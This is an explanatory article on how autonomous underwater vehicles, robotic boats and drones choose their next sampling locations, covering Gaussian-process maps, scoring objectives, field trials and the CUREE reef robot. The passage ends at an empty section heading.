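# Autonomous field robots that choose their own sampling targets

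## How a robot decides where to sample next

An autonomous field robot collects scientific measurements outdoors without a person steering it. Oceanographers use such robots to record the temperature, chemistry, depth and life of lakes and seas, and ecologists fly them over wildlife. In most missions the robot follows a route planned beforehand. In adaptive sampling, software uses the measurements already made to choose the next place to measure. *Using a long-range autonomous underwater vehicle to find and sample harmful algal blooms* (Zhang, Kieft and colleagues, 2024) cites a method from as early as 1996 for finding hydrothermal vents by moving a vehicle toward higher readings. Adaptive sampling is still the exception. Most marine deployments use a single vehicle on a single mission, often with little autonomy and direct human supervision, according to *A new paradigm for marine ecological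 monitoring through swarm intelligence, digital twins, and Human–Swarm interaction*.

### The vehicles and what limits them

An autonomous underwater vehicle, or AUV, is an untethered robot that steers itself during a mission. Many are torpedo-shaped and use a propeller. The REMUS 600, developed at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, is 3 m long, weighs 300 kg, works at depths down to 600 m and carries about 5 kWh of battery. The long-range AUV of the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) in California is about the same length, but its designers built it for endurance. At 0.8 m per second, a slow walk, it can run for 12 days and cover 800 km on one charge. Underwater gliders are designed for even greater endurance. They have no propeller. They sink and rise by changing their buoyancy, and their wings turn some of that vertical motion into forward motion.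 This saves a lot of energy but makes them slow.

Robotic boats stay on the surface, where satellite positioning and radio both work. Their endurance varies widely. In *A Unified Experimental Architecture for Informative Path Planning*, Mendoza Barrionuevo, Seck Diop and colleagues (2026) ran a boat on a park lake in Seville and limited it to 925 m per mission to save energy, which is roughly half an hour at its top speed of about 0.5 m per second. NOAA's *Saildrone research fleet to circle Antarctica for 5 years* announces a voyage by robotic sailing boats. Aerial drones cover ground much faster than anything in the water and usually keep a radio link to their pilot, but small ones have to land within an hour.

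Navigation is harder underwater because satellite signals do not reach a submerged vehicle. The vehicle instead estimates its position by dead reckoning, using its speed and heading to add up the distance travelled. MBARI's vehicle measures its speed over the bottom with sound pulses, but its position error still grows until it surfaces for a satellite fix. *Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a flipper-driven AUV strayed noticeably from its planned path in a trial off Barbados, partly because of strong currents and partly because the route-planning software ignored how the vehicle turns.

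Sensors have a short range underwater. Cameras see less far in murky water, and many chemical and optical instruments measure only the water right at the vehicle. Communication with operators is also poor, since radio hardly travels through seawater and acoustic modems are slow, delayed and noisy. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a submerged vehicle has to make its planning decisions on board, without waiting for an operator. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds that these limits worsen one another. For instance, a manoeuvre that gathers more information may use up the battery, and one that makes good progress on the task may let the position estimate drift.

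### Fixed surveys and the adaptive loop

The standard way to use a limited battery is to follow a fixed survey route, often a set of parallel lines called a lawnmower pattern. This covers the area evenly, requires no prediction of where the interesting things are, and lets everyone know in advance where the vehicle will be. In 2016 MBARI's vehicle surveyed Lake Michigan this way, on transects of 410 and 560 km. But on a lawnmower route, the vehicle samples empty water as thoroughly as a dense patch of algae. Zhang and colleagues consider such grids good for general surveys but inefficient for finding a short-lived patch quickly.

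An adaptive robot replaces the fixed route with a loop:

1. It takes a reading, or a string of readings along its way, and records where it took them.
2. Software adds the new readings to a map. The map holds a prediction for every place in the area, including places the robot has not visited, and usually a measure of how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Software gives each candidate destination or route a score for how useful the measurements there should be. The formula for this score is the robot's objective.
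4. The robot travels to the best-scoring place, or along the best-scoring route, and the loop starts again. It ends when the robot has used up its allowance of energy, distance or time.

In informative path planning, software scores whole routes under a travel budget. *Uncertainty-guided informative path planning for ecological monitoring using autonomous surface vehicles* (Chavez-Galaviz, Bloss and Mahmoudian, 2026) defines the problem as finding the path P with the largest information value I(P) among those that the vehicle can physically follow and whose length c(P) is no more than a budget B. Choosing what to include in I is as much a scientific decision as an engineering one.

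The loop can run on modest hardware. In a lake trial reported in *Schur-MI* (2026), a robotic boat mapped the lake bed with sonar while a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card, updated the map and replanned the rest of the boat's 20 waypoints. The Seville boat instead sent each reading over the mobile phone network to a server, which returned the next waypoint. A phone link works on a park lake but would not work for a vehicle under the sea.

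How often the robot updates its map also matters. In simulations, Chavez-Galaviz and colleagues varied how far a boat travelled between map updates while keeping the total distance the same. With updates every 50 m, the map largely determined the path, and a sophisticated planner had little advantage over a simpler one. With updates every 200 m, the boat had to follow each plan for longer, and the quality of the planner mattered more.

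### Trigger rules

The simplest adaptive robots skip the map. They follow a fixed survey until a reading meets some preset criterion, and then do something extra.

*Autonomous Water Sampler for Oil Spill Response* (Gomez-Ibanez, Kukulya and colleagues, 2022) describes a sampling system built around a REMUS 600 underwater vehicle. The vehicle carries a fluorometer, which shines ultraviolet light into the water and measures the glow from dissolved organic material, including oil. The operator sets a minimum reading and a margin above the background level, and can set different values for making extra passes and for taking a water sample. For example, a reading 10% above background might trigger extra passes, while 20% might also trigger a water sample. When a reading meets the first criterion, the vehicle leaves its grid line and spirals around the point of highest fluorescence. If the reading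 also meets the sampling criterion, the vehicle then circles that point while a pump runs for 90 seconds to flush and fill a one-litre glass bottle. It then returns to the grid.

In August 2019 the team tried this over natural oil seeps off Santa Barbara, California. The vehicle ran 19 missions in five days and covered 126 km. On 13 of the missions fluorescence never reached the sampling threshold, which suggests how hard plumes are to find even in a place known for its seeps. On the seventh mission the vehicle recorded high readings at six places along one line and filled a bottle at each.

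Hydrocarbon levels in all the samples were low, and close to those in the bottles of distilled water that the team had carried as blanks. The trigger may still have responded to oil, because a holographic camera on the vehicle recorded droplets at the six places, and the fluorescence peaked deeper than the chlorophyll did, which makes algae a less likely cause. Gomez-Ibanez and colleagues interpret the chemistry as a sign that the site had very little oil, and want further trials in stronger plumes. The rule worked as written, but it is less clear whether it selects water worth analysing.

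A trigger rule also depends on someone knowing the background signal. Off Santa Barbara, background fluorescence was stable because few rivers there carry fluorescent plant matter into the sea. In an estuary, river water would probably trigger sampling at the same percentage thresholds. The rule also responds only to what the vehicle happens to cross, so it can't help decide where to look.

MBARI's vehicle searches for the centre of an algae patch by measuring chlorophyll, a sign of algae. It moves up and down through the water as it travels, recording the highest chlorophyll reading on each pass. It probes north, west, south and east in turn. Each outward leg ends when chlorophyll drops below a set fraction of that leg's maximum or the vehicle reaches a distance limit. The vehicle then returns to the best spot on that leg, makes a right-angle turn and tries again, moving closer to the centre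 over many legs. It can get stuck on a small local peak if the distance limit is too short, or may lose the patch if the limit is too long.

In Lake Erie in August 2021, the vehicle started in water with about 30 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre and, after searching for ten hours, reached a patch with about 50. Staff on shore then set a sampling trigger of 45.1. This kind of search is a good way to find a peak, but it doesn't estimate conditions in the rest of the lake or show whether there is a bigger patch elsewhere.

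### Predicting the places nobody has measured

To compare places it has not visited, a robot needs a predicted value and an uncertainty for each one. The usual tool for this is a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which relies mainly on a rule for how strongly the values at two places are correlated. Typically the correlation is close to 1 for neighbouring points and fades towards 0 with distance, so a measurement provides a lot of information about its surroundings and almost none about distant places.

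The general formulas, which *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) sets out for underwater use, involve a matrix of correlations among all the measured places. With a single measurement they shrink to something one can do by hand. Suppose that before any measurement the model predicts 0 everywhere (0 here means "average") with a variance of 1, and that the sensor has no noise. The robot measures a value y at one place. At another place, whose correlation with the first is r, the model now gives:

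- prediction = r × y
- variance = 1 − r²

Suppose the robot measures y = 2, well above average. At a nearby place with r = 0.8, the prediction is 1.6 and the variance falls from 1 to 0.36. At a distant place with r = 0.2, the prediction is only 0.4 and the variance is still 0.96. A robot programmed only to reduce its uncertainty would therefore sample the distant place next.

The meaning of "near" depends on the correlation rule. A common choice is r = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the two places and the length ℓ sets how quickly the correlation r fades. With ℓ = 100 m, the correlation is 0.8 at 67 m and 0.2 at about 179 m.

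The measured values, y, do not appear in the variance formula, so the remaining uncertainty depends on where the robot measures and not on what it finds. Software can therefore calculate how much a visit would reduce the uncertainty before the robot goes. But a robot that chooses targets by uncertainty alone, under a fixed correlation rule, could have had its whole route computed before launch. The Barbados team planned their route this way, on a laptop at the surface, after fitting a Gaussian process to 490 earlier samples.

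Readings can change the route in one of two ways. The software can re-estimate the correlation rule as data come in, which the boat in *Schur-MI* did. Or the objective can include both the predicted values and their uncertainty, which it must do if the robot is searching for the highest concentration of something.

The correlation rule is an assumption and can be a poor one. The formula above treats a flat sandy bottom and the broken edge of a reef alike. Chavez-Galaviz and colleagues use a more flexible version that mixes several rules and lets the mixture vary from place to place. As the mission goes on, the computation grows with the cube of the number of samples, so twice as many samples take roughly eight times the work. To limit this, the researchers cap the number of samples in each model, and for large areas they propose dividing the map into tiles with a separate model for each.

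### When adapting pays off

A robot that uses error bars to choose where to sample will go to the wrong places if they are wrong. Hafezi and Papalia (2026) give the clearest picture of this so far in *Closed-Loop Adaptive Sampling on a Generative Ocean Model*. They simulated 1,800 ten-day missions by fleets of 20, 50 or 200 robots in two regions off the US coasts. Instead of a Gaussian process, they used a learned ocean model that produces 25 different forecasts, and they took the disagreement among the forecasts as the uncertainty. Every six hours, the robots took measurements, the model incorporated the readings, and the software picked the next locations.

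The adaptive fleets mostly had lower errors. For salinity in the Mid-Atlantic region, with 200 robots, the average error was 0.406 units for the better adaptive method and 0.516 for a lawnmower survey. For temperature off California, with 50 robots, the lawnmower survey had a slightly lower error, at 0.466 °C against 0.487, but the gap was too small to separate the two reliably. Disagreement among the forecasts was a weak guide to where they were wrong in that region. It was a worse guide for the Mid-Atlantic temperature forecast that started on 2 August 2022, when the largest errors were in areas where the 25 forecasts agreed. Steering by uncertainty there was barely better than random movement with 50 robots and worse with 200, whereas a lawnmower survey could still cross those areas by chance.

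There is less evidence from real water. Of the 15 planning methods from earlier work that Mendoza Barrionuevo and colleagues tabulate, only two had run on a physical vehicle, one on a ground robot and one on aerial drones, and none of the methods designed for AUVs had. In their own trial at Seville, two adaptive methods and a lawnmower pattern produced very similar maps of the lake's conductivity, apparently because the lake was simple enough for any reasonable spread of samples to capture it. In simulation, Chavez-Galaviz and colleagues report 24% less error on average than rival planners, but their field test used an earlier, simpler planner and a simulated sensor.

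The case for adaptive robots rests on patchy, moving or rare phenomena, which evenly spaced samples would mostly miss. In Lake Erie, the MBARI vehicle happened to pass one spot several times, and chlorophyll there rose from about 36 to 53 micrograms per litre in 11 hours, probably because a current had carried the patch north. A lawnmower map that took a day to make would have blurred the two states together. Satellites cover the whole lake at once, but clouds spoil half of the images on average.

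A robot that chooses its own sampling targets raises two problems that a fixed survey mostly avoids. First, its goal must be defined by something it can measure or predict, so fluorescence has to stand in for oil, chlorophyll for toxic algae and, for the reef robot CUREE, sound for biodiversity. Second, it may disturb the animals it studies. Fish and whales may flee from a vehicle, and a robot that keeps returning to where they are densest will spend more time near them than one on a fixed line.

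On Lake Erie, operators in several US states supervised the vehicle, conferring over Slack about what it should do next. At one point it drifted on the surface for an hour and a half while they looked at the data. Zhang and colleagues have since combined the search and the sampling into a single mission that needs no human decision between the two.

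## Turning a scientific question into a score the robot can maximise

The score that an adaptive robot maximises is useful only if a high score means progress on the scientific question. Scientists and engineers turn the question into a score in three steps, and can make mistakes at each one.

### From question to objective

Researchers first define the target quantity, the specific thing they want to know, such as the mean density of fish over a whole reef or the location of the coral that gets the most sunlight. A robot can rarely measure the target quantity directly, so they choose a proxy, a signal that its sensors can measure and that should rise and fall with the target quantity. Finally, they write the objective, the score the robot maximises, which has to be calculated from the map's predictions of the proxy.

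*Adaptive Sampling of Transient Environmental Phenomena with Autonomous Mobile Platforms* (Preston, 2019) describes a robot boat trial in Barbados that went through all of these steps. Biologists who study how ultraviolet light affects coral look for the most exposed coral head on a reef, so the target quantity was that coral head's location. The proxy was depth, which an echo sounder measures easily. The objective scored each place by how much a depth reading there would reveal about the shallowest point on the reef.

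Each step could have gone wrong. A study of sunlight needs shaded coral to compare with the most exposed coral. The shallowest point might be bare rock, which an echo sounder can't distinguish from coral. And a formula that rewarded any shallow reading would have sent the boat to every shallow patch on the reef.

Sometimes one proxy stands in for another. In *Informative Path Planning to Estimate Quantiles for Environmental Analysis*, Rayas Fernández, Denniston and colleagues (2022) used the brightness of aerial images at a wavelength of 400 nanometres as a proxy for chlorophyll in a lake. Chlorophyll is in turn a proxy for the amount of algae. If the question is about poisoning, the amount of algae is also just a rough proxy, because only some algae make toxins. The reef robot CUREE relies on an even looser link, between sound and biodiversity.

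Better planning cannot correct a poor proxy. According to MIT News' *Autonomous system improves environmental sampling at sea*, chemicals can build up in crevices far from the leak they came from, and a robot that follows high readings may wrongly identify the crevice as the source. A good search method will move the robot on if readings are higher elsewhere, but if the crevice has the highest reading in the area, even a perfect search for the maximum will end there.

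### Four cells, four answers

The choice of objective matters even when everyone agrees on the proxy and the map. Suppose the map has four unvisited cells, all equally far away, and the robot has enough battery left to visit only one. For each cell, the map gives a predicted mean m and a standard deviation s, which measures how far off the prediction is likely to be.

| Cell | Predicted mean (m) | Standard deviation (s) | m + 1.5s | Chance that the map puts the cell on the wrong side of 5 |
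|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.5 | 8.75 | almost 0 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 9.0 | 0.31 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 6.5 | 0.50 |

A robot that goes where the predicted mean is highest will visit A. This suits a scientist who needs one bottle of water that is almost certain to have a high concentration. The sample improves the map very little, because the prediction for A is already good.

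A robot that goes where the map is least certain visits C. That choice suits someone who wants an accurate map of the whole area and has no special interest in high values.

The upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted mean, so a cell scores well if its value is probably high or is uncertain enough that it could be high. An engineer chooses the multiplier, and 1.5 selects B, anything below 1.33 selects A, and anything above 3 selects C.

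The last column is for a scientist who wants to know where the value exceeds 5, perhaps because 5 is the legal limit for a pollutant. According to the map, A is almost certainly above the limit, so a visit there would be wasted. D has an even chance of being above it, so a robot that goes to the most uncertain cell visits D.

### Reducing uncertainty everywhere

For a general-purpose map, a common objective is entropy, a measure of how spread out the possible values are. Under a Gaussian process, the entropy at one place is ½ log(2πe s²). This increases with s and does not depend on m, so cell C scores highest.

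That holds only while the software models the measured value itself. In simulations of algae sampling, Kemna, Kroemer and Sukhatme, in *Pilot Surveys for Adaptive Informative Sampling*, modelled the logarithm of chlorophyll instead, because blooms tend to produce small areas with very high values and large areas with low ones. The entropy then becomes ½ log(2πe s²) + m, where m and s now describe the logarithm, so the score depends on the predicted value again. If the figures for the four cells were logarithms, the entropy rule would select A. An engineer who switched to logarithms only to fit the data better would therefore also change the robot's goal. Kemna and colleagues point out that the change sends the robot towards blooms, which biologists probably want to see anyway.

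*Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty* sets a limit on the variance instead of the usual budget. Its planners search for the shortest route that brings the variance below that limit at every point on a grid. To do this quickly, the software first computes which grid points a single measurement would cover, meaning bring under the limit. If the variance is 1 beforehand and the sensor has no noise, a measurement covers every point whose correlation with the measured location is at least √(1 − V), where V is the limit, so V = 0.36 requires a correlation of at least 0.8. The simpler of the two planners repeatedly adds the location that covers the most uncovered points, then joins the locations into a short route. Extra measurements cannot raise the variance, so the limit still holds when all the measurements on the route are combined.

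The researchers compared the new planner with HexCover on elevation data for part of Oregon. HexCover is an older method that also guarantees a limit on variance, but it assumes the same correlation rule everywhere. With the limit at 70% of the highest variance left after a short first survey, HexCover needed 437 measuring locations and a 784 m route, while the new planner needed 87 locations and a 210 m route. A second version of the planner, which weighs each location's coverage against the extra travel, needed 90 locations and a 205 m route. When the researchers gave this version a travel budget 20 m shorter than the route it would otherwise have chosen, it produced a 190 m route and slightly exceeded the variance limit.

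Both methods kept the variance within the guaranteed limit, but HexCover's map was more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.11 against 0.22, mainly because it took five times as many measurements. The guarantee limits the uncertainty that the model calculates, but it does not usefully limit the map's error relative to the real terrain if the correlation rule is wrong. In a lake trial, a robot boat strayed from its planned path but still brought the calculated variance under the limit, which was half of the highest value left by its first survey.

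### Finding the highest value

For years, robots looking for a peak usually maximised the upper confidence bound, m + ks, where m is the predicted value at a location, s is the uncertainty in that prediction and k is a multiplier. Flaspohler, Preston and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Information-Guided Robotic Maximum Seek-and-Sample in Partially Observable Continuous Environments* that as the robot takes more measurements, s shrinks everywhere and the score approaches m. Places that are high but clearly not the highest therefore keep high scores. The robot keeps visiting them, although the scientists want as many samples as possible from the highest place.

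The obvious fix is to give the robot one point for each sample within some distance of the true maximum and nothing for any other sample. That matches what the scientists want, but the robot doesn't know where the maximum is, and a score that is zero almost everywhere gives it no direction. Flaspohler and colleagues' planner, PLUMES, instead scores a place by how much a measurement there would reduce the uncertainty about the highest value on the map. The calculation goes as follows:

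1. The software draws a random complete map that agrees with the readings so far, and notes its highest value, z. It repeats this many times to get a collection of plausible maxima.
2. For each place and each z, it computes g = (z − m)/s, the number of standard deviations by which the prediction falls short of that maximum.
3. The score is the average over all the z values of gφ(g)/(2Φ(g)) − log Φ(g), where φ is the bell curve and Φ(g) is the area under it to the left of g. The smaller g is, the higher the score.

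The four cells show why the score shifts from exploring to exploiting without a hand-tuned multiplier. If the plausible maximum is 8.5, g is smallest at A. It is smallest at B for any maximum between about 8.7 and 12, and at C above 12. Early in a mission, the random maps differ and some contain very high peaks, which favours uncertain places like C. As the robot takes more readings, the plausible maxima converge on the real one and the score concentrates near its location.

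PLUMES also plans several moves ahead. It simulates sequences of moves and the readings they might produce, then takes the first move of the most promising sequence. In 50 simulated missions in a 10 m square, it collected a median of 199 samples near the maximum. A planner that also looked several moves ahead but used the upper confidence bound collected 171, one that looked only a single move ahead collected 148, and a lawnmower survey collected 27. Many of the missions with the upper confidence bound collected fewer than 50. All four methods mapped the whole area about equally accurately.

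The Barbados trial was much smaller. The boat worked in a 50 m square on a fringing reef and could travel 1,000 m per mission, which took about 45 minutes. There was time for one run with PLUMES and one lawnmower run. PLUMES took 524 samples within 10 m of the shallowest coral head, and the lawnmower took 63. Their final estimates of its location were off by 1.78 m and 8.75 m respectively. One run each is too few to show how often PLUMES would do better. The trial also relied on a dense survey of the same reef from the day before, which supplied both the boat's correlation rule and the reference answer. So the trial showed that the search can work on a real reef, with waves and a noisy sensor, when someone has already measured how bumpy the reef is.

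### Finding a boundary

A manager of a fish farm doesn't need the exact peak of an algal bloom, but does need to know which water is in it. Beaudin, Kristiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Gaussian Process Propagation for Adaptive Path Planning*, treat water as part of a bloom when its chlorophyll exceeds a threshold T. The chance that the map puts a place on the wrong side is

p = Φ(−|m − T| / s)

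which gives the last column of the table when T = 5. A place is doubtful if its prediction is close to the threshold, or if its uncertainty is large compared with its distance from the threshold.

The simplest way to turn p into an objective is to visit the cell with the highest p, which is D. Beaudin and colleagues instead choose the route that leaves the smallest total p over the whole map. Future readings are unknown during planning, so the software keeps each m fixed and only shrinks s. D sits exactly on the threshold, so its p stays at 0.5 however small s gets, and a visit there seems to achieve nothing. If a visit removes nearly all the uncertainty in one cell and none in the others, the best choice by this measure is B, where p drops from 0.31 to almost zero. In reality, a visit to D would also settle which side of the threshold it is on. A cell exactly on the threshold is an extreme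 case, but it shows that two reasonable formulas for the same goal can send the robot to different places.

The simulated map had 1,024 cells, each 150 m wide. The objective also penalises each metre of travel by 0.001, so a kilometre's detour is worthwhile only if it removes at least one unit of p, for instance by resolving two cells that were each at 50:50. Someone has to choose the size of this penalty, because biology does not determine it.

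In simulated missions of 25 waypoints, a planner that looked five waypoints ahead classified more of the area correctly than either a planner that looked one ahead or a route fixed before launch. The gap in total p between the long-range planner and the fixed route was small. Beaudin and colleagues attribute this to the starting map, which came from an ocean model with artificial error added and was already nearly right. They then used a wave-propelled boat at a coastal site with strong tides and wind, and had to add penalties for adverse wind and current because the boat could barely move against them. The long-range planner did better there too, but the comparison is weak because the sea changed between runs and the short-range planner had less time.

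### Sampling across the range of values

Some studies need samples from the whole range of conditions. A biologist with nine bottles may want water at each decile of chlorophyll, where the first decile is the level that 10% of the lake falls below, the second is 20%, and so on. A robot that looks for the highest chlorophyll level would fill all nine bottles with similar water.

Such levels are called quantiles, and Rayas Fernández and colleagues built a planner in 2022 to estimate them. The standard error of a quantile q is √(q(1 − q)) / (√n × p(v)), where n is the number of measurements, v is the estimated level and p(v) is how common values near v are. The robot scores a move by how much the expected readings would change these standard errors, plus a small bonus for visiting uncertain places. After the survey, separate software suggests where people should fill the bottles, which can include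 places the robot never visited.

The researchers simulated the planner on two aerial images of Clear Lake in California and two chlorophyll surveys of a reservoir. They tried three sets of quantiles on each, with three runs per combination. Averaged over the four environments, the planner's median error was 10.2% lower than with the entropy objective, which spreads measurements over the area. The gain was modest and not uniform, and entropy did better on the quartiles of one lake image, for example. An objective designed to find maxima estimated even the top quantiles poorly, apparently because it concentrated on a single peak and so overestimated the high values in general.

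In a field test, a drone photographed 20 of 100 positions over a grassy field, using greenness as a proxy for plant health. It missed a large green area but still suggested nine varied places to sample. The test showed that the system runs on a real drone, but there was no reference survey to check its suggestions against.

### Finding a rare species through its habitat

All of these objectives rely on nearby places having similar values, which does not hold for a rare coral. A robot may cross most of a reef without seeing one colony, and an empty patch of seabed gives the robot little information about which way to go next. Ecologists have long used habitat to predict where species live, and robots can do the same, since habitat is easier to see and changes more gradually.

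*Adaptive multi-altitude search and sampling of sparsely distributed natural phenomena* (Todd, McCammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner for an underwater vehicle that can fly high or low over a reef. From high up, the vehicle sees a wide area and can tell coral from rock or sand, but it can see the species it is looking for only from low down. The expected number of colonies in a cell is the sum of the densities for each seabed type, each weighted by the probability that the cell is that type. Suppose there are two colonies per cell on coral, 0.5 on rock and none on sand. A cell that is 50% likely to be coral, 30% rock and 20% sand then has an expected 1.15 colonies. The planner maximises a weighted sum of the expected colonies on the low parts of the route and the uncertainty about seabed type on the high parts. In simulation, it found up to 36% more colonies than a lawnmower survey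 over most of the time the lawnmower survey took. But someone has to supply the densities beforehand, and on a new reef they may be unknown.

In *Autonomous Search for Sparsely Distributed Visual Phenomena through Environmental Context Modeling*, Chen, Manderson and colleagues (2026) avoid this by letting the robot learn the habitat as it goes. An operator finds one colony and clicks on a few patches of it in a single image. A general-purpose vision model, DINOv2, turns each of the 1,369 small patches in an image into a list of numbers, and the system treats patches with similar lists as the same kind of thing. Random patches from the rest of the image represent the habitat. Whenever the robot finds the species again, it adds 25 background patches to its collection, dropping the oldest once it has 200. At each step it moves to the neighbouring cell that best matches the species and its habitat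 together, or to a random unvisited one if nothing matches.

The researchers tested this by replaying simulated routes over about 4,000 real photographs of two 20 m square reef sites in the US Virgin Islands, with three coral species and 100 random starting points. At one site, Yawzi Point, sea fans grew mostly on one side. After 40% of the time a lawnmower survey needs to cover the whole site, the adaptive robot had seen 75% of the sea fans, compared with 10% for the lawnmower survey. Some of that gap probably depends on where the lawnmower survey started, since from the other side it would have reached the sea fans early. Following habitat alone worked about as well as following sightings of the species alone, and combining the two worked better than either. A model that only distinguished hard ground from sand did worst, so the robot had evidently learned more than that corals grow on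 rock.

At the second site, Tektite, sea fans were spread across the whole reef. The adaptive robot found sea fans faster at first, but it got stuck around local clusters and the lawnmower eventually found more. So this objective suits a mission that may end early or an area too big to cover. A lawnmower is still better if there is time to see everything and the count has to be complete. Chen and colleagues haven't yet run the method on a robot.

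### Spreading effort over the interesting places

An objective based only on the single best destination can keep a robot in one spot too long. Another approach assigns each part of the map a share of the mission time. If interest were proportional to the predicted mean, the four cells would get 36%, 27%, 14% and 23% of the robot's time. Engineers call a route ergodic when the time the robot spends in each place matches a target distribution like this one.

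Govindarajan, Naveed and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity-Driven Adaptive Mission Planning for a Solar-Powered Autonomous Surface Vessel*, used this approach to measure wind over Jordan Lake in North Carolina. They were interested in places where the wind is close to the rated speed of a turbine, the speed it is designed for. Their planner measures knowledge by clarity, which is 1/(1 + variance), so it is near 1 where the map is certain and near 0 where it knows nothing. Clarity decays when the boat stays away, since the wind changes. The target clarity for a place is

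q × exp(−λ(m − w)²)

where w is the rated speed, q is the clarity wanted at exactly that speed and λ sets how picky the planner is. With λ = 0 every place gets the same target. The boat divides its time in proportion to the shortfall, meaning the target clarity minus the actual clarity wherever that is positive.

In simulations, making the boat more selective sometimes made its map of the whole lake less accurate. When half the lake had suitable wind and nothing changed over time, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased the share of measurements in suitable wind from 47% to 85% and slightly improved the whole map. When small pockets of suitable wind moved around, a λ of 0.02 increased the share from 11% to 31% but also increased the whole map's error by 15%. The share reached 80% at a λ of 0.1 but was only 32% at 0.25, apparently because the boat was overreacting to its latest local estimates.

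The researchers then tried 36 combinations of rated speed and wind pattern. Adapting to the readings always put more measurements in suitable wind, by 15.5 percentage points on average. But in 35 of the 36 combinations it also left a larger true shortfall in clarity than treating the whole lake alike, by about 10% on average, even though the planner is meant to reduce that shortfall. The boat computes the shortfall from its own map. If the map wrongly shows poor wind in a place the boat hasn't visited, the target there is low, the boat stays away, and the mistake persists. When the simulation gave the planner the true targets, the shortfall fell by about 9%, so the main fault was in the targets rather than the route planning.

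On the lake, the boat made three pairs of missions, each with one adaptive run and one on fixed lines. In every pair, the average wind was closer to the rated speed on the adaptive run. In the first pair, for example, it was off by 0.08 m per second, against 0.53 on the fixed lines. But readings far above and far below the rated speed can cancel out in an average. With the spread of the readings included, the typical distance from the rated speed in the first pair was about 2.1 m per second for both runs. In the other two pairs the adaptive run was closer, at 1.8 against 2.5 and 2.0 against 2.8. The wind also changed between the runs in each pair, so even these differences are hard to attribute to the planner.

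### Looking for something new

When scientists don't know what a site contains, they may not have a target quantity, but they can give the robot an objective that rewards novelty. A simple version scores each observation as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it based on everything seen so far. A view with a probability of one half scores 1, and a view with a probability of one in a thousand scores about 10. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier system, ROST, that learned the visual themes of a reef as it travelled and adjusted its exploration to them.

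A score that rewards novelty suits a first visit, when an unexpected find is worth more than a good estimate of the average. But it doesn't distinguish a new species from a plastic bag, and it can keep the robot observing random noise indefinitely, because noise never becomes predictable. An operator can partly correct this by telling the robot which finds are interesting, so that it can learn a better score.

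### When the model's settings are unknown

Every objective that uses a Gaussian process needs m and s, which depend on settings such as the correlation length ℓ. Nobody knows the right ℓ at a new site, so the robot has to estimate it from good samples, which it can't choose without an estimate of ℓ.

If a setting is wrong, a measurement can make predictions worse than having no data. Suppose a map has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and ℓ is set to 100 m when its true value is 30 m. The robot measures one place exactly. For a point 67 m away, the software uses a correlation of 0.8, so it predicts 0.8 times the reading and reports a variance of 0.36. The real correlation is only 0.08, and the average squared error of the prediction is about 1.5. Ignoring the measurement and predicting the average would give an error of 1.0. The robot will also skip the area around that point because the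 reported variance there is low.

Most trials avoid this problem by taking the settings from another source. PLUMES used the dense survey from the day before. Beaudin and colleagues fitted ℓ to a larger set of ocean-model data, and Govindarajan and colleagues took their settings from historical wind records. Rayas Fernández and colleagues set theirs by experiment and report that this was difficult. *Robotic Planning under Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Environments in Expeditionary Science* (2022), from the PLUMES group, lists training a model of changing conditions while using it among the main difficulties that the system exposed.

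For a site with no earlier data, the robot can start with a pilot survey, a short run used only to estimate the settings. The planners with guaranteed uncertainty began with a pilot route through ten spread-out points, which gave 544 depth readings on the test lake. A pilot's route is hard to choose because there is no model yet to guide it. A route that only visits the corners and crosses the middle may miss a small bloom, and random points may all land in one part of the area.

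In 2018 Kemna and colleagues compared four pilot surveys that range between these extremes. In each, the robot picks its next waypoint at random with a probability proportional to exp(D/τ), where D is the distance from the path so far. A small τ makes distant points far more likely and produces a cross over the area, while a large τ makes all points almost equally likely. They simulated six patterns of algae in a 400 by 200 m area, with 30 missions for each combination of survey and pattern, and counted the pilot survey's time as part of the mission. After the pilot survey, the robot re-estimated its settings every 500 seconds.

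In five of the six patterns, all the adaptive missions produced a good map sooner than a lawnmower survey did. Differences between the pilots were mostly too small to be sure of, though the more spread-out ones did better early on in some patterns. It is more worrying that in some missions the robot never arrived at a usable model, and its map was still far off when time ran out. By the end, the cross-shaped pilot averaged 2 such outliers in 30 missions and the random one 1.2. The best of the four, with τ = 6, averaged 0.7, and the lawnmower averaged 0.3.

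## How a reef robot uses sound to look for biodiversity

CUREE, the Curious Underwater Robot for Ecosystem Exploration, is a small AUV that engineers at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution built to study coral reefs. They want it to find biological hotspots, which on a reef can be as small as one coral head surrounded by fish. Searching with cameras alone is slow, so CUREE also carries hydrophones (underwater microphones) and uses sound as a proxy for life.

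Much of a reef's sound comes from animals hidden from view. Snapping shrimp live in crevices and inside sponges, and they close one large claw so fast that a bubble forms and collapses with a crack. *Listening forward* (Mooney, Di Iorio and colleagues, 2020), a review of acoustic methods for measuring marine biodiversity, puts a snap at about 190 decibels on the underwater scale, and boat crews can hear the combined snapping through the hull. The review also describes a Mediterranean marine reserve where hydrophones revealed a dense population of a cusk-eel species that divers had not recorded in decades of monthly fish counts.

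### The robot

*CUREE* (Girdhar, McGuire and colleagues, 2023) describes a 25 kg vehicle, also called CUREE, that fits into two cases small enough to check in on a commercial flight. It runs for several hours on one or two batteries. Six thrusters let it move sideways as well as forwards and up and down, which helps it avoid collisions close to coral. One pair of cameras faces forwards and another faces down, and a computer in its head runs the vision software. A second vehicle can follow it on the surface to supply satellite positions and relay data by radio, but CUREE can work without it.

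The cameras are useful only within about 5 m. The hydrophones have a much longer range, but thruster noise overwhelms the recording, so CUREE has to stop whenever it records. This is still an improvement on the older options for mapping sound across a reef. A fixed recorder covers one spot, a drifting one goes wherever the current takes it, and an underwater glider is not maneuverable enough for shallow water.

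### From crackle to map

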